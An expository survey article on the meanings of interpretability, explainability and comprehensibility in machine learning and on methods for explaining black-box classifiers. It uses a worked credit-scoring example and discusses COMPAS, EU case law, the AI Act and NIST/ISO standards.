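# Interpretability, explainability and comprehensibility of machine-learning models, and the methods for explaining black-box classifiers

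## Black-box classifiers and the four problems of explaining them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Programmers can write such a function by hand, but in machine learning an algorithm derives it from examples. These examples form the training set, and each consists of the features of a past case (such as an income, an age or the pixels of a photograph) and its correct class. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until the outputs match most of the recorded classes. The developers then run the function on a test set of cases not used in training and count how many it classifies correctly.

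Training a classifier does not guarantee that anyone can follow the resulting function. A decision tree with five questions is easy to follow, but it is hard to follow a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of trees, or a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of weighted sums. Researchers say such models lack interpretability, explainability or comprehensibility, but they disagree on how to use these terms. In one workable usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. It is explainable if someone can produce an account of it or its decisions, possibly with a separate method. Comprehensibility depends on whether a particular reader can understand and use that account, which can be tested. Much of the research concerns post hoc explanations, which are produced after training for models that were not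 built to be understood.

### Secret models and complicated ones

*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box as a model whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot interpret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) similarly describes a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. A company can end the secrecy around a proprietary model by publishing its formula, which may turn out to be trivial, but publishing the millions of weights in a neural network does little to help readers understand it.

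*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, gives commercial, regulatory and technical reasons for wanting an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, has clauses on automated decisions from which some lawyers derive a right to an explanation, though others dispute how far that right extends. Guidotti and colleagues open their survey with a list of cases where people acted on a classifier's output. They consider the need for explanations urgent, but concede that a classifier can remain opaque if nobody acts on its output.

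COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what people later did. Guidotti and colleagues report that black people who did not reoffend had received a high-risk rating twice as often as white people who did not, and white reoffenders had received a low-risk rating twice as often as black reoffenders. This comparison needs only scores and later records, so it holds whatever the formula contains, but it does not show what causes the difference. Rudin also points out that people type in the more than 130 inputs the score needs, and that if 1 per cent of entries are wrong, more than half of all forms contain at least one mistake (with 130 independent entries, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent). A defendant who cannot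 see how the inputs lead to the score has little chance of noticing that a typing error determined the outcome.

A model may also have learned to rely on the wrong features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They hand-picked the 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten test predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a feature it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with the decisive regions marked, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

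Guidotti and colleagues retell this case without mentioning that the researchers built the flaw in on purpose. The case is evidence that an explanation can help people spot such a flaw, but weaker evidence than the increase from 12 to 25 suggests, because no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Because the flaw was deliberate, the case is not evidence of how often classifiers go wrong in this way.

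A third case from the survey is a study of 500,000 credit records, in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three large American credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. A gap of that size can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. At least one of these scores must be a poor guide to the borrower's creditworthiness, and the borrower cannot tell which without knowing the reasons for the scores.

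### A lender with eight kinds of applicant

A much smaller credit score can make the methods concrete. Suppose a lender has trained a model on its past loans, and training has produced this score for the prospect of repayment:

f = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.1H + 0.3SH − 0.2D

S stands for a steady income, H for a long credit history and D for existing debt. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The lender approves at a score of 0.5 or more. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant:

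| Steady income (S) | Long credit history (H) | Existing debt (D) | Score (f) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | approve |

The term 0.3SH is an interaction, which means it adds to the score only when both features are present. A steady income therefore adds 0.3 to the score of someone without a long credit history and 0.6 to the score of someone with one, so no single number describes its effect. Large models contain many such interactions, but this model has only one, and anyone can check an explanation of the model against its formula.

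The applicant who wants an explanation has a steady income and existing debt but no long credit history (S = 1, H = 0, D = 1). The score is 0.3, and the lender rejects the application. The model is a black box to the applicant because its workings are secret, so they know only what they entered on the form and the result they received.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Guidotti and colleagues write b for the black box and c for an interpretable predictor, a model such as a short list of rules whose working a person can follow. In post hoc work c is usually a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate b. Two percentages describe how good these models are. Let x be a case in the test set, y its correct class, and b(x) and c(x) the classes that the two models assign to it. Then

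accuracy of b = (number of test cases with b(x) = y) ÷ (number of test cases)

fidelity of c = (number of test cases with c(x) = b(x)) ÷ (number of test cases)

Comparing c(x) with the true label y gives the accuracy of the surrogate c. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions, including the wrong ones.

The lender example shows how a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. Suppose a test set contains eight past borrowers, one of each kind in the table, and that the four with a steady income repaid and the other four did not. The lender's model is right about seven of them. Its one error is to refuse the borrower with a steady income, a debt and no long history, who repaid. Let the surrogate be the rule "approve whoever has a steady income". Its accuracy is 8/8, but its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent, because it disagrees with the lender's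 model about that borrower. The applicant who asked for an explanation is of the same kind, so the rule cannot explain the refusal, since it would approve the loan.

Rudin makes this objection to surrogates in general. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a person reading the explanation does not know whether theirs is one of them. An auditor who wants a rough picture of the lender's policy may accept 87.5 per cent fidelity, but an applicant has only one case, and the surrogate either agrees with the black box on it or does not.

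An explanation with perfect fidelity matches all of a model's outputs, but it may still misrepresent how the model computed them. Suppose that everyone in the lender's records with a steady income also has a company pension, and nobody else does. A rule about pensions would then match the lender's decisions exactly as often as the rule about income, although the formula contains no term for pensions. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and not only what it output. Rudin accuses ProPublica of confusing the two in its study of COMPAS. Besides comparing error rates, the journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may well depend on race only through its correlation with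 age and criminal record. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the linear model cannot establish whether COMPAS itself depends on race in other ways. Outsiders have trouble finding out by other means while the formula is secret.

### The four problems

The survey's main contribution is to separate four tasks that researchers had all described as "opening the black box". Three of them start with a finished black box, while the fourth does not use one. Guidotti and colleagues define each task formally, specifying its inputs and required outputs. Below, F stands for any process that a method uses, X for a set of cases and x for a single case.

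Given b and X, the *model explanation problem* is to find an explanation E that people can interpret, by way of an interpretable global predictor c_global = F(b, X). The "explanation logic" ε then turns this predictor into the explanation, E = ε(c_global, X). Often c_global is a decision tree that is itself the explanation, so ε changes nothing. But ε may also condense a large tree into a ranking of features for a reader with less time or expertise. In the lender's case, the explanation should give the rules it uses to decide on applications in general.

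In the *outcome explanation problem* the input is b and one case x. The explanation is e = ε(c_local, x), where c_local = F(b, x) is an interpretable local predictor. The local predictor has to account for b only at x, so it can be simpler than a global one. It might be a small decision tree grown from cases that resemble x, and the explanation would be the path x takes through it. An example is explaining to a loan applicant with a steady income, existing debt and no long credit history why the lender refused them.

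The *model inspection problem* is less demanding. Given b and X, the method must produce a visual or verbal representation, r = F(b, X), of some property of b. It needs no surrogate and does not try to explain the whole logic of b. For example, an analyst at the lender might want to know how much the score changes when an applicant's credit history goes from short to long.

The *transparent box design problem* is to learn, from a training set D of cases with their correct classes, a predictor c that is itself interpretable, either globally or at least for each single decision. The definition does not include a black box. For example, the lender might try to train a short list of rules on the same repayment records and use that list in place of the formula.

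The definitions set no minimum fidelity or maximum size, so a tree with ten thousand leaves and a rule that is wrong half the time could both technically count as solutions. Guidotti and colleagues say in the surrounding text that the surrogate should mimic the black box and stay small enough for people to manage, but they do not specify how closely or how small, and they complain elsewhere that hardly anyone measures comprehensibility. The boundaries between the problems are also unclear. Many methods for neural networks mark the decisive pixels of an image without building a local predictor. The survey classes these methods under outcome explanation by treating the marked region itself as the predictor, which stretches the meaning of the term.

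Most solutions to the first two problems share a procedure that the survey calls reverse engineering. The researcher feeds cases to the black box, records its answers, and trains the interpretable predictor on those answers as if they were true. The cases may be real, random variations on real ones, or artificial. This procedure assumes that the researcher can query the black box at will and knows every feature it uses. Guidotti and colleagues state both assumptions but set them aside for lack of literature. The assumptions can fail outside the laboratory. For example, the applicant has only one answer from the lender, though a regulator might obtain thousands.

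Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the first three problems need to arise at all. Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions people should solve the fourth problem rather than the other three. She argues that when the data come as a table of meaningful features, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. For example, a model of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and the main gains came from interpreting the models and correcting the data. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the opposite tendency, with accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but they grant that simple models do well on simpler problems.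 The two positions partly overlap. Rudin's argument applies to a loan application with a dozen entries, but she calls interpretability much harder to define for photographs, and claims only that some forms of it come without loss of accuracy. An applicant who is refused a loan also has no say in which model the lender trains, and needs an answer about the one in use.

### Sorting the methods

Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the type of explanation produced, which they call the explanator. Two of the eight types they list are decision trees and decision rules. Feature importance gives each feature a weight, and a saliency mask does the same for the regions of an image or the words of a text. Sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots show how the output responds when inputs vary. A prototype is a typical case used for comparison. Activation maximization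 searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit of a neural network. Guidotti and colleagues also sort methods by the type of model they can explain (neural networks, tree ensembles and so on) and the type of data (tables, images or text).

Four tables list the methods, one table for each problem:

| Problem | Starting point | Entries | Most frequent explanator |
|---|---|---|---|
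| Model explanation | black box and a set of cases | 25 | decision tree (12) |
| Outcome explanation | black box and one case | 22 | saliency mask (12) |
| Model inspection | black box and a set of cases | 20 | activation maximization (7) |
| Transparent box design | training data only | 10 | decision rules (7) |

The total is 77 entries for 74 different works, because three works appear under two problems each. All three are listed under outcome explanation and a neighbouring problem, another sign that the problems are not sharply separated. Only two of the 77 entries deal with text alone.

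The survey's last major criterion is whether a method needs the black box's internals. A generalizable method, now usually called model-agnostic, needs only inputs and outputs. A model-specific method depends on a particular kind of model and uses something inside it, such as the gradients of a neural network (the rates at which its output changes with each input) or the branches of the trees in a forest. Several early methods that their inventors presented for neural networks only query the network, so they are generalizable and would work equally well on the lender's formula. A model-specific method can exploit details that a model-agnostic one misses, as Mumuni and Mumuni note, but somebody has to grant access to them. The applicant could use only a model-agnostic method, and the lender could use either.

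This distinction has outlasted the rest of the scheme, as has the one between global explanations, which cover the whole model, and local explanations, which cover a single decision. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over explanations, still sorts post hoc methods by these two distinctions and credits the Pisa survey with them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses the same vocabulary and warns that an explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, which is true of every post hoc method. *GFGE* points out that hybrid methods, such as those that use feature scores to guide the search for a changed case, can carry several valid labels at once.

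### What the 2018 scheme leaves out

In 2023 the same Pisa laboratory published a successor to the survey that sorts methods first by the user's data (tables, images, text, and more briefly time series and graphs) and then by the type of explanation the user wants, whereas the 2018 scheme begins with the researcher's problem. It still labels each method as global or local, model-agnostic or model-specific, and post hoc or built in. The successor also reports tests of the methods. The four compared on tabular data all reached fidelities above 90 per cent, but none was notably stable, meaning that similar cases could receive quite different explanations.

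The successor gave two types of explanation their own categories. The first is the counterfactual explanation, an input close to the original that would have received a different decision. It shows the refused applicant what would have to be different for the lender to approve. The 2018 tables include two methods that do something similar, one under feature importance and the other under decision rules. Counterfactual explanation now counts as a main branch; *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a study of how explanation plots display in right-to-left languages, for example, lists counterfactual methods alongside gradient-based and surrogate-based ones. The second new category is concept attribution, which scores named concepts, such as "stripes" in recognizing zebras, rather than pixels, as a saliency map does.

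Another family of methods traces an output back to the training cases that most influenced it. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) calls this sample-level explanation, in contrast to feature-level explanation. For the lender, such a method would point to the past borrowers whose records led the model to count debt so heavily. A prototype in the 2018 sense differs because it is a typical case that may have had no special influence on training. Guidotti and colleagues omit this family, although they cite the 2017 paper that brought its best-known technique, influence functions, into machine learning. They cite it only in a passage about how slight alterations to data can mislead a network.

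Two more groups of methods have since emerged with language models, and Mumuni and Mumuni cover both at length. The first group interprets large language models. The second uses a language model, or a model trained on both pictures and text, to explain some other black box. These methods do not fit the scheme of b and c well, because a prose explanation of the lender does not classify new applicants. The fidelity formula cannot be applied until a reader has turned the prose into predictions.

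## What the three words mean

Machine-learning researchers have no agreed definitions of interpretability, explainability or comprehensibility. Some treat the words as synonyms. Others distinguish them in different ways, partly because some apply the words to the model, some to the explanation that comes with it, and some to a model and a particular reader together. The claim that decision trees are interpretable may therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

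Usage also varies between fields. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". These appeared clearly more often in cognitive science than in computer vision, language processing or neural-network research. Cognitive scientists used the words near "participant" and "task", while machine-learning researchers used them near "model" and the names of their data. A string search also counts sentences that explain a theorem, for example, so the results indicate what each community discussed, not how it would define the words.

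### Properties of the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that anyone who claims it for a model should state which one they mean. The main division is between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, for example from a saliency map or from similar cases. Transparency has three levels:

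- *Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output.
- *Decomposability* is a property of the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "blood pressure over 150" at one node of a tree.
- *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

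The lender's formula, f = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.1H + 0.3SH − 0.2D, is simulatable, since anyone can add up its five terms. It is also decomposable, although explaining the term 0.3SH takes a full sentence. Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the lender trained it, which we can't tell from the formula.

Lipton uses the three levels to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Linear models often need such inputs to predict as well as a deep network, which can work on raw data whose features are meaningful. Even readable weights can mislead, since the association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.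 Lipton also reports that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear method for estimating probabilities. By Lipton's standard, the company would also need to specify which kind of interpretability it means.

Later papers keep the three terms but differ on the meaning of the third, algorithmic transparency. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) still ties it to training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts interpretable models by the three levels, requires only that the mathematical process from input to output be open to inspection. Under a literal reading,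 a deep network with published weights meets that condition, yet deep networks are Lipton's example of models that lack algorithmic transparency. A citation to Lipton is therefore not enough to establish what an author means by the term.

Rudin uses "interpretable" more narrowly, for models that provide their own explanations and need no second model to explain them. She says no single definition could suit every field. Usually the designer restricts the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain, for example that more debt should never raise a credit score. For tabular data, she considers sparsity a useful measure of interpretability, because people can handle only about seven items at once. She places interpretable models on a range, from those that let a reader see how all the variables act together to those with one light restriction, such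 as a score that must rise with income. She describes an "explanation", in current usage, as a separate model that imitates a black box. She would rather call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they need not reflect what the black box computes.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses different definitions. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to connect that interpretation with existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Similarly, the lender's formula would be just as interpretable if it ended in +0.2D. But it would be hard to explain, because it would reward applicants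 for being in debt, and a credit expert would have to find a reason for that or suspect an error in the data.

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that a model must be interpretable to some degree to be explainable, since someone has to identify a piece of its behaviour before relating it to theory. Partial interpretation may be enough. A fast neural network that replaces a slow physical simulation can remain largely opaque, as long as physicists know where its predictions hold and where they fail, and understand both in terms of the physics. This sense of "explainable" suits a scientist comparing a model with a theory, but it offers little to a refused loan applicant, who has no theory of credit to compare the model with.

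### Properties of the explanation

Guidotti and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain, or to provide meaning, in terms a human can understand, and they use comprehensibility as a synonym. They describe an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to people. Fidelity measures how accurately the explanation matches the black box, but the survey has only rough estimates of comprehensibility, based on size. The right size also depends on the situation. A person facing a disaster needs something short, a loan officer may have time for a fuller explanation, and experts sometimes prefer a larger model.

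Doran and colleagues distinguish between concepts that Guidotti and colleagues combine. An *opaque* system is a black box whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow. In an *interpretable* system, users can see, study and understand the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. A *comprehensible* system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, which users rely on to work out how the output relates to the input.

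Suppose a network labels a photograph "factory" and adds a caption listing the machines and conveyor belts in it. The user knows that factories contain such things, so the label seems reasonable. Doran and colleagues call this system comprehensible, but it can still be opaque because the caption doesn't describe the network's calculations. They compare the system to a doctor who tells a patient in general terms what the tests indicated but goes through the technical reasoning with colleagues. Comprehensibility in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the user, since some people accept a loose connection between the caption's words and the label and others do not.

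Interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the user to work out the explanation, so two users may explain the same decision differently. Doran and colleagues therefore add a fourth category, *truly explainable* systems, which do this reasoning themselves. In their proposed design, a reasoning engine deduces the label from the emitted symbols and a knowledge base, which might record that conveyor belts occur in factories. Every user would then get the same explanation, but it still might not describe how the network reached its decision. The deduction could be valid even if the network had recognized the factory by the colour of its floor.

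*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines comprehensibility differently, as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. The paper traces the idea to the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski, who wanted learning programs to produce descriptions like those a human expert would give after observing the same things. (Donald Michie, another machine-learning pioneer, proposed a definition that experimenters can test on people.) A caption does not meet Michalski's standard because it describes one photograph, not the general knowledge that the program extracted from its examples. The network in the factory example is therefore comprehensible by Doran and colleagues' definition but not by Barredo Arrieta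 and colleagues'.

### Properties that depend on a reader

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also distinguish interpretability, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, from explainability, which covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. They call the first passive and the second active. They say a definition of explainability must name an audience, because the details that satisfy an engineer may be useless to a customer. The survey does not keep to this scheme throughout. Its glossary defines interpretability as "the ability to explain", which is not really passive, and links explainability to Guidotti and colleagues' interface. The active sense also fits post hoc methods poorly, because there someone else runs a separate program on the model, which does nothing to clarify itself.

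*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) defines interpretability relative to a particular person, the "judge". A predictor is interpretable to the degree that the judge can understand how it decides by considering the predictor alone. Leblanc calls interpretability an opinion because two judges may view the same predictor quite differently. This goes too far if it means that nobody can check a judge's claim. A judge who claims to understand a decision tree can try to predict its outputs for new applicants and compare those predictions with the actual outputs.

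*GFGE* defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something such as a model, an event or an account. It defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. These definitions cover several readers in one process. At the lender, an analyst might interpret the formula and write a letter to the applicant, who then has to interpret the letter. The applicant may not understand the letter even if the analyst understood the formula perfectly. Most other definitions don't name this failure, though it is the one an applicant is most likely to notice.

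### Should the words be synonyms?

*GFGE* finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model is explainable. A third group uses the two words interchangeably.

Two recent papers contradict each other about interpretability and explainability without disagreeing about any model. Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, associates interpretability with an overall understanding of a model and explainability with post hoc accounts of single decisions. Raj gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. A heat map can mark the pixels that made the network read a 7 while the network as a whole stays opaque, so a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues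 write that such models generally do not exist, but they define the words differently. By their definitions, the heat map is already a partial interpretation, and it becomes an explanation only when someone relates it to knowledge of the subject. Raj's pairing of post hoc methods with single decisions also does not always hold. A surrogate tree for a whole black box is post hoc but global, and following one applicant's path through an interpretable tree is local but needs no post hoc method.

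Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, argue for a smaller vocabulary. They merge comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability into interpretability, which they define by two features of an explanation. It must be clear, in that it provides a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases, and parsimonious, in that it takes a compact form. They keep explainability as a broader term. A system is explainable if its model is interpretable, or if a model that is not interpretable comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. A faithful explanation contains enough information to compute the output for a given input, and it is true to the model. (Markus and colleagues call this "fidelity", a wider sense than the share of matching outputs.)

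Markus and colleagues see no practical need for Doran and colleagues' distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems. They argue that if nobody can see inside a system, any explanation of it will be less accurate, and its lower fidelity will already reflect that. The argument works where someone can measure fidelity. It does not help much with the captioned photograph, because nobody can compute the network's label from the caption with any certainty, and an outsider cannot check whether the caption is true to the network. Calling such a system "opaque" warns people of this in a way that a missing fidelity score does not. Clarity and parsimony are also imperfect substitutes for understanding. A one-line letter in the lender's internal codes could be consistent and compact, and the applicant would still not know what it meant. Markus and colleagues concede that how useful an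 explanation is depends on the user's expertise, but their two criteria do not mention the user.

Leblanc argues for distinguishing interpretability from explainability because they provide different knowledge. Someone who can follow a predictor may still not know which training cases shaped it, how to trick it, or what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different on a graph but produce nearly the same fitted line, so the line does not reveal which data set it came from. Explanation methods can provide some of the missing information, and Leblanc recommends using them on interpretable models, where the methods' flaws do less damage.

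The lender's formula is a small example that supports this view. A refused applicant who reads it learns that debt lowers the score by 0.2, but must do a further calculation to find that without the debt the score would have been exactly 0.5, enough for approval. An author who uses the two words as synonyms cannot say briefly that the formula is interpretable but the refusal is still unexplained. Anyone searching the literature will still find that the words overlap. Leblanc notes that many papers on "interpretability" are about what he calls explainability, but not the other way round.

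### Four systems under seven definitions

Four systems show how the three words differ. The first is a three-level decision tree for the lender. It refuses anyone without a steady income, approves everyone else who has a long credit history, and approves the rest only if they have no debt. The tree makes the same eight decisions as the lender's formula. The second is a tree with 5,000 leaves, trained on many more features. The third is a random forest of 500 trees that gives every feature a score for each decision. The fourth is the opaque network that labels a photograph "factory" and adds a caption.

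Some of the verdicts below come directly from the works. For example, Doran and colleagues class decision trees as interpretable. The others apply a definition to a system that the definition's authors did not discuss.

| Definition | Three-level tree | Tree with 5,000 leaves | Forest with feature scores | Network with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | interpretable, which also means comprehensible | only one path at a time | black box, with an explanation if the scores are an accurate proxy | black box; the caption is not a proxy for it |
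| Lipton | simulatable and decomposable | decomposable; simulatable one path at a time | post hoc interpretability | post hoc interpretability |
| Doran and colleagues | interpretable | interpretable | comprehensible | comprehensible but opaque |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | transparent and comprehensible | less comprehensible as size grows | explainable to a suitable audience | explainable only if the caption clarifies how the network functions |
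| Rudin | interpretable | too large to be sparse | black box with summary statistics | black box |
| Markus and colleagues | explainable | faithful but not parsimonious, so not explainable | explainable only if the scores are faithful | not explainable unless someone shows the caption to be faithful |
| Gambhir and colleagues | interpretable and explainable | interpretable in parts | partly interpretable; explainable if the scores make sense to credit experts | neither, on the strength of the caption alone |

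Only the three-level tree satisfies everyone, and only if its questions use features people understand, such as income. If the questions were about "feature 17" instead, a person could still simulate the tree but would not know what its parts meant, so it would no longer be decomposable.

Authors disagree about the large tree because some classify models by type and others by size. Doran and colleagues list decision trees as interpretable without limiting their size. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* points out that a very large number of simple rules would prevent anyone from working out a decision in their head. Both views have some merit because, as Lipton explains, a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path a single case takes. A tree of yes-or-no questions with 5,000 leaves contains 4,999 questions, but if it is balanced, no applicant has to answer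 more than 13 of them, since 13 questions are enough to separate 8,192 leaves. An applicant could follow their own refusal in a minute, while an auditor who wants to know the lender's policy would have to read 5,000 rules. The tree is therefore locally interpretable but, for practical purposes, not globally interpretable.

A forest lacks even this local advantage. If each of its 500 trees asks an applicant 13 questions, the applicant has to check 6,500 answers and count the votes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* still lists random forests as inherently interpretable, along with single trees and linear regression. Guidotti and colleagues count all ensembles as black boxes. They also count support vector machines, which classify cases by their position relative to a boundary between the classes, as black boxes, although Doran and colleagues consider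 them interpretable. On forests, Guidotti and colleagues are more convincing, because nobody could do the calculation by hand in reasonable time. Feature scores give a shorter explanation but omit how the features combine. In the lender's formula, the effect of a steady income depends on the applicant's credit history, so the income score for one decision does not let a reader predict the next.

The definitions differ most over the caption. Lipton regards captions as interpretations that may accompany a classification, but warns that a post hoc explanation can be both plausible and misleading. In the systems Lipton describes, a second model writes the caption from the first model's internal representations, and the caption need not mention what determined the label. Doran and colleagues count the result as comprehensible because a user can reason about it, but Markus and colleagues would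 want evidence that it is true to the network. A reader who learns only that the system is "comprehensible" therefore cannot tell whether its captions have been shown to be true to the network or are only something a user can reason about.

These cases support using separate words for following a model (interpretability), producing an account of it (explainability) and understanding that account (comprehensibility). A person may be able to follow one decision of the large tree but not the whole model, and a reader can understand the caption even if it does not describe the network. The drawback is that no single word sums up whether a system is acceptable.

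### What the law and the standards require

European courts have had to decide what explanation an affected person can demand, without defining the terms. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to provide, and the court ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen,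 requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

The Court added that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but that it might be appropriate to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender who used the eight-row table could therefore not satisfy the applicant by sending the formula, although the formula is interpretable on almost any definition. The lender could write that the applicant would have received the loan without the existing debt, or with a long credit history. The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible explanation that does not match the scoring, which may cause difficulties for companies that can explain a black box only post hoc. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the information to the supervisory authority or the court,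 which weighs the competing interests. National law must not ban all access to trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act uses "interpret" for what an organisation does with a system's output and "explanation" for what it owes the people affected. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. These systems include those a bank might use to score individuals' credit. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions, such as the bank's customers, a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

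The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety rules. Article 13 follows these dates. Article 86 is not one of the developers' duties, and the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, has passed. But the right in Article 86 covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether an applicant can make much use of it before December 2027. Until then, the right that the Court interpreted in C-203/22 is more dependable.

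The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the physicists' usage, in which interpretability concerns the mechanism and explainability the wider context. NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) avoids this conflict by naming separate requirements. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for.

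The international standards bodies use "explainability" as their umbrella term. ISO (2025) published the technical specification TS 6254 on explainability and interpretability in September 2025. The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as the property of a system that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. A model has intrinsic interpretability if its structure or content represents its decision process intelligibly. According to a note, millions of parameters usually do not qualify. The draft has two definitions of "black box", a system that outsiders can access only through its outputs and a system that lacks intrinsic interpretability. It does not define comprehensibility.

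The draft is less strict about what counts as a reason. It defines an explanation as either a rationale or a justification, expressed in a form humans can understand. A rationale identifies what the system based its decision on. A justification only has to be a sufficient reason for the decision, whether or not the system used it. A caption that lists conveyor belts could therefore justify the label "factory", and so count as an explanation, even if the network had relied on the colour of the floor. A lender could likewise justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debt when its model had decided on other grounds, though that would not be enough under the ruling in C-203/22.

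## How comprehensibility is measured

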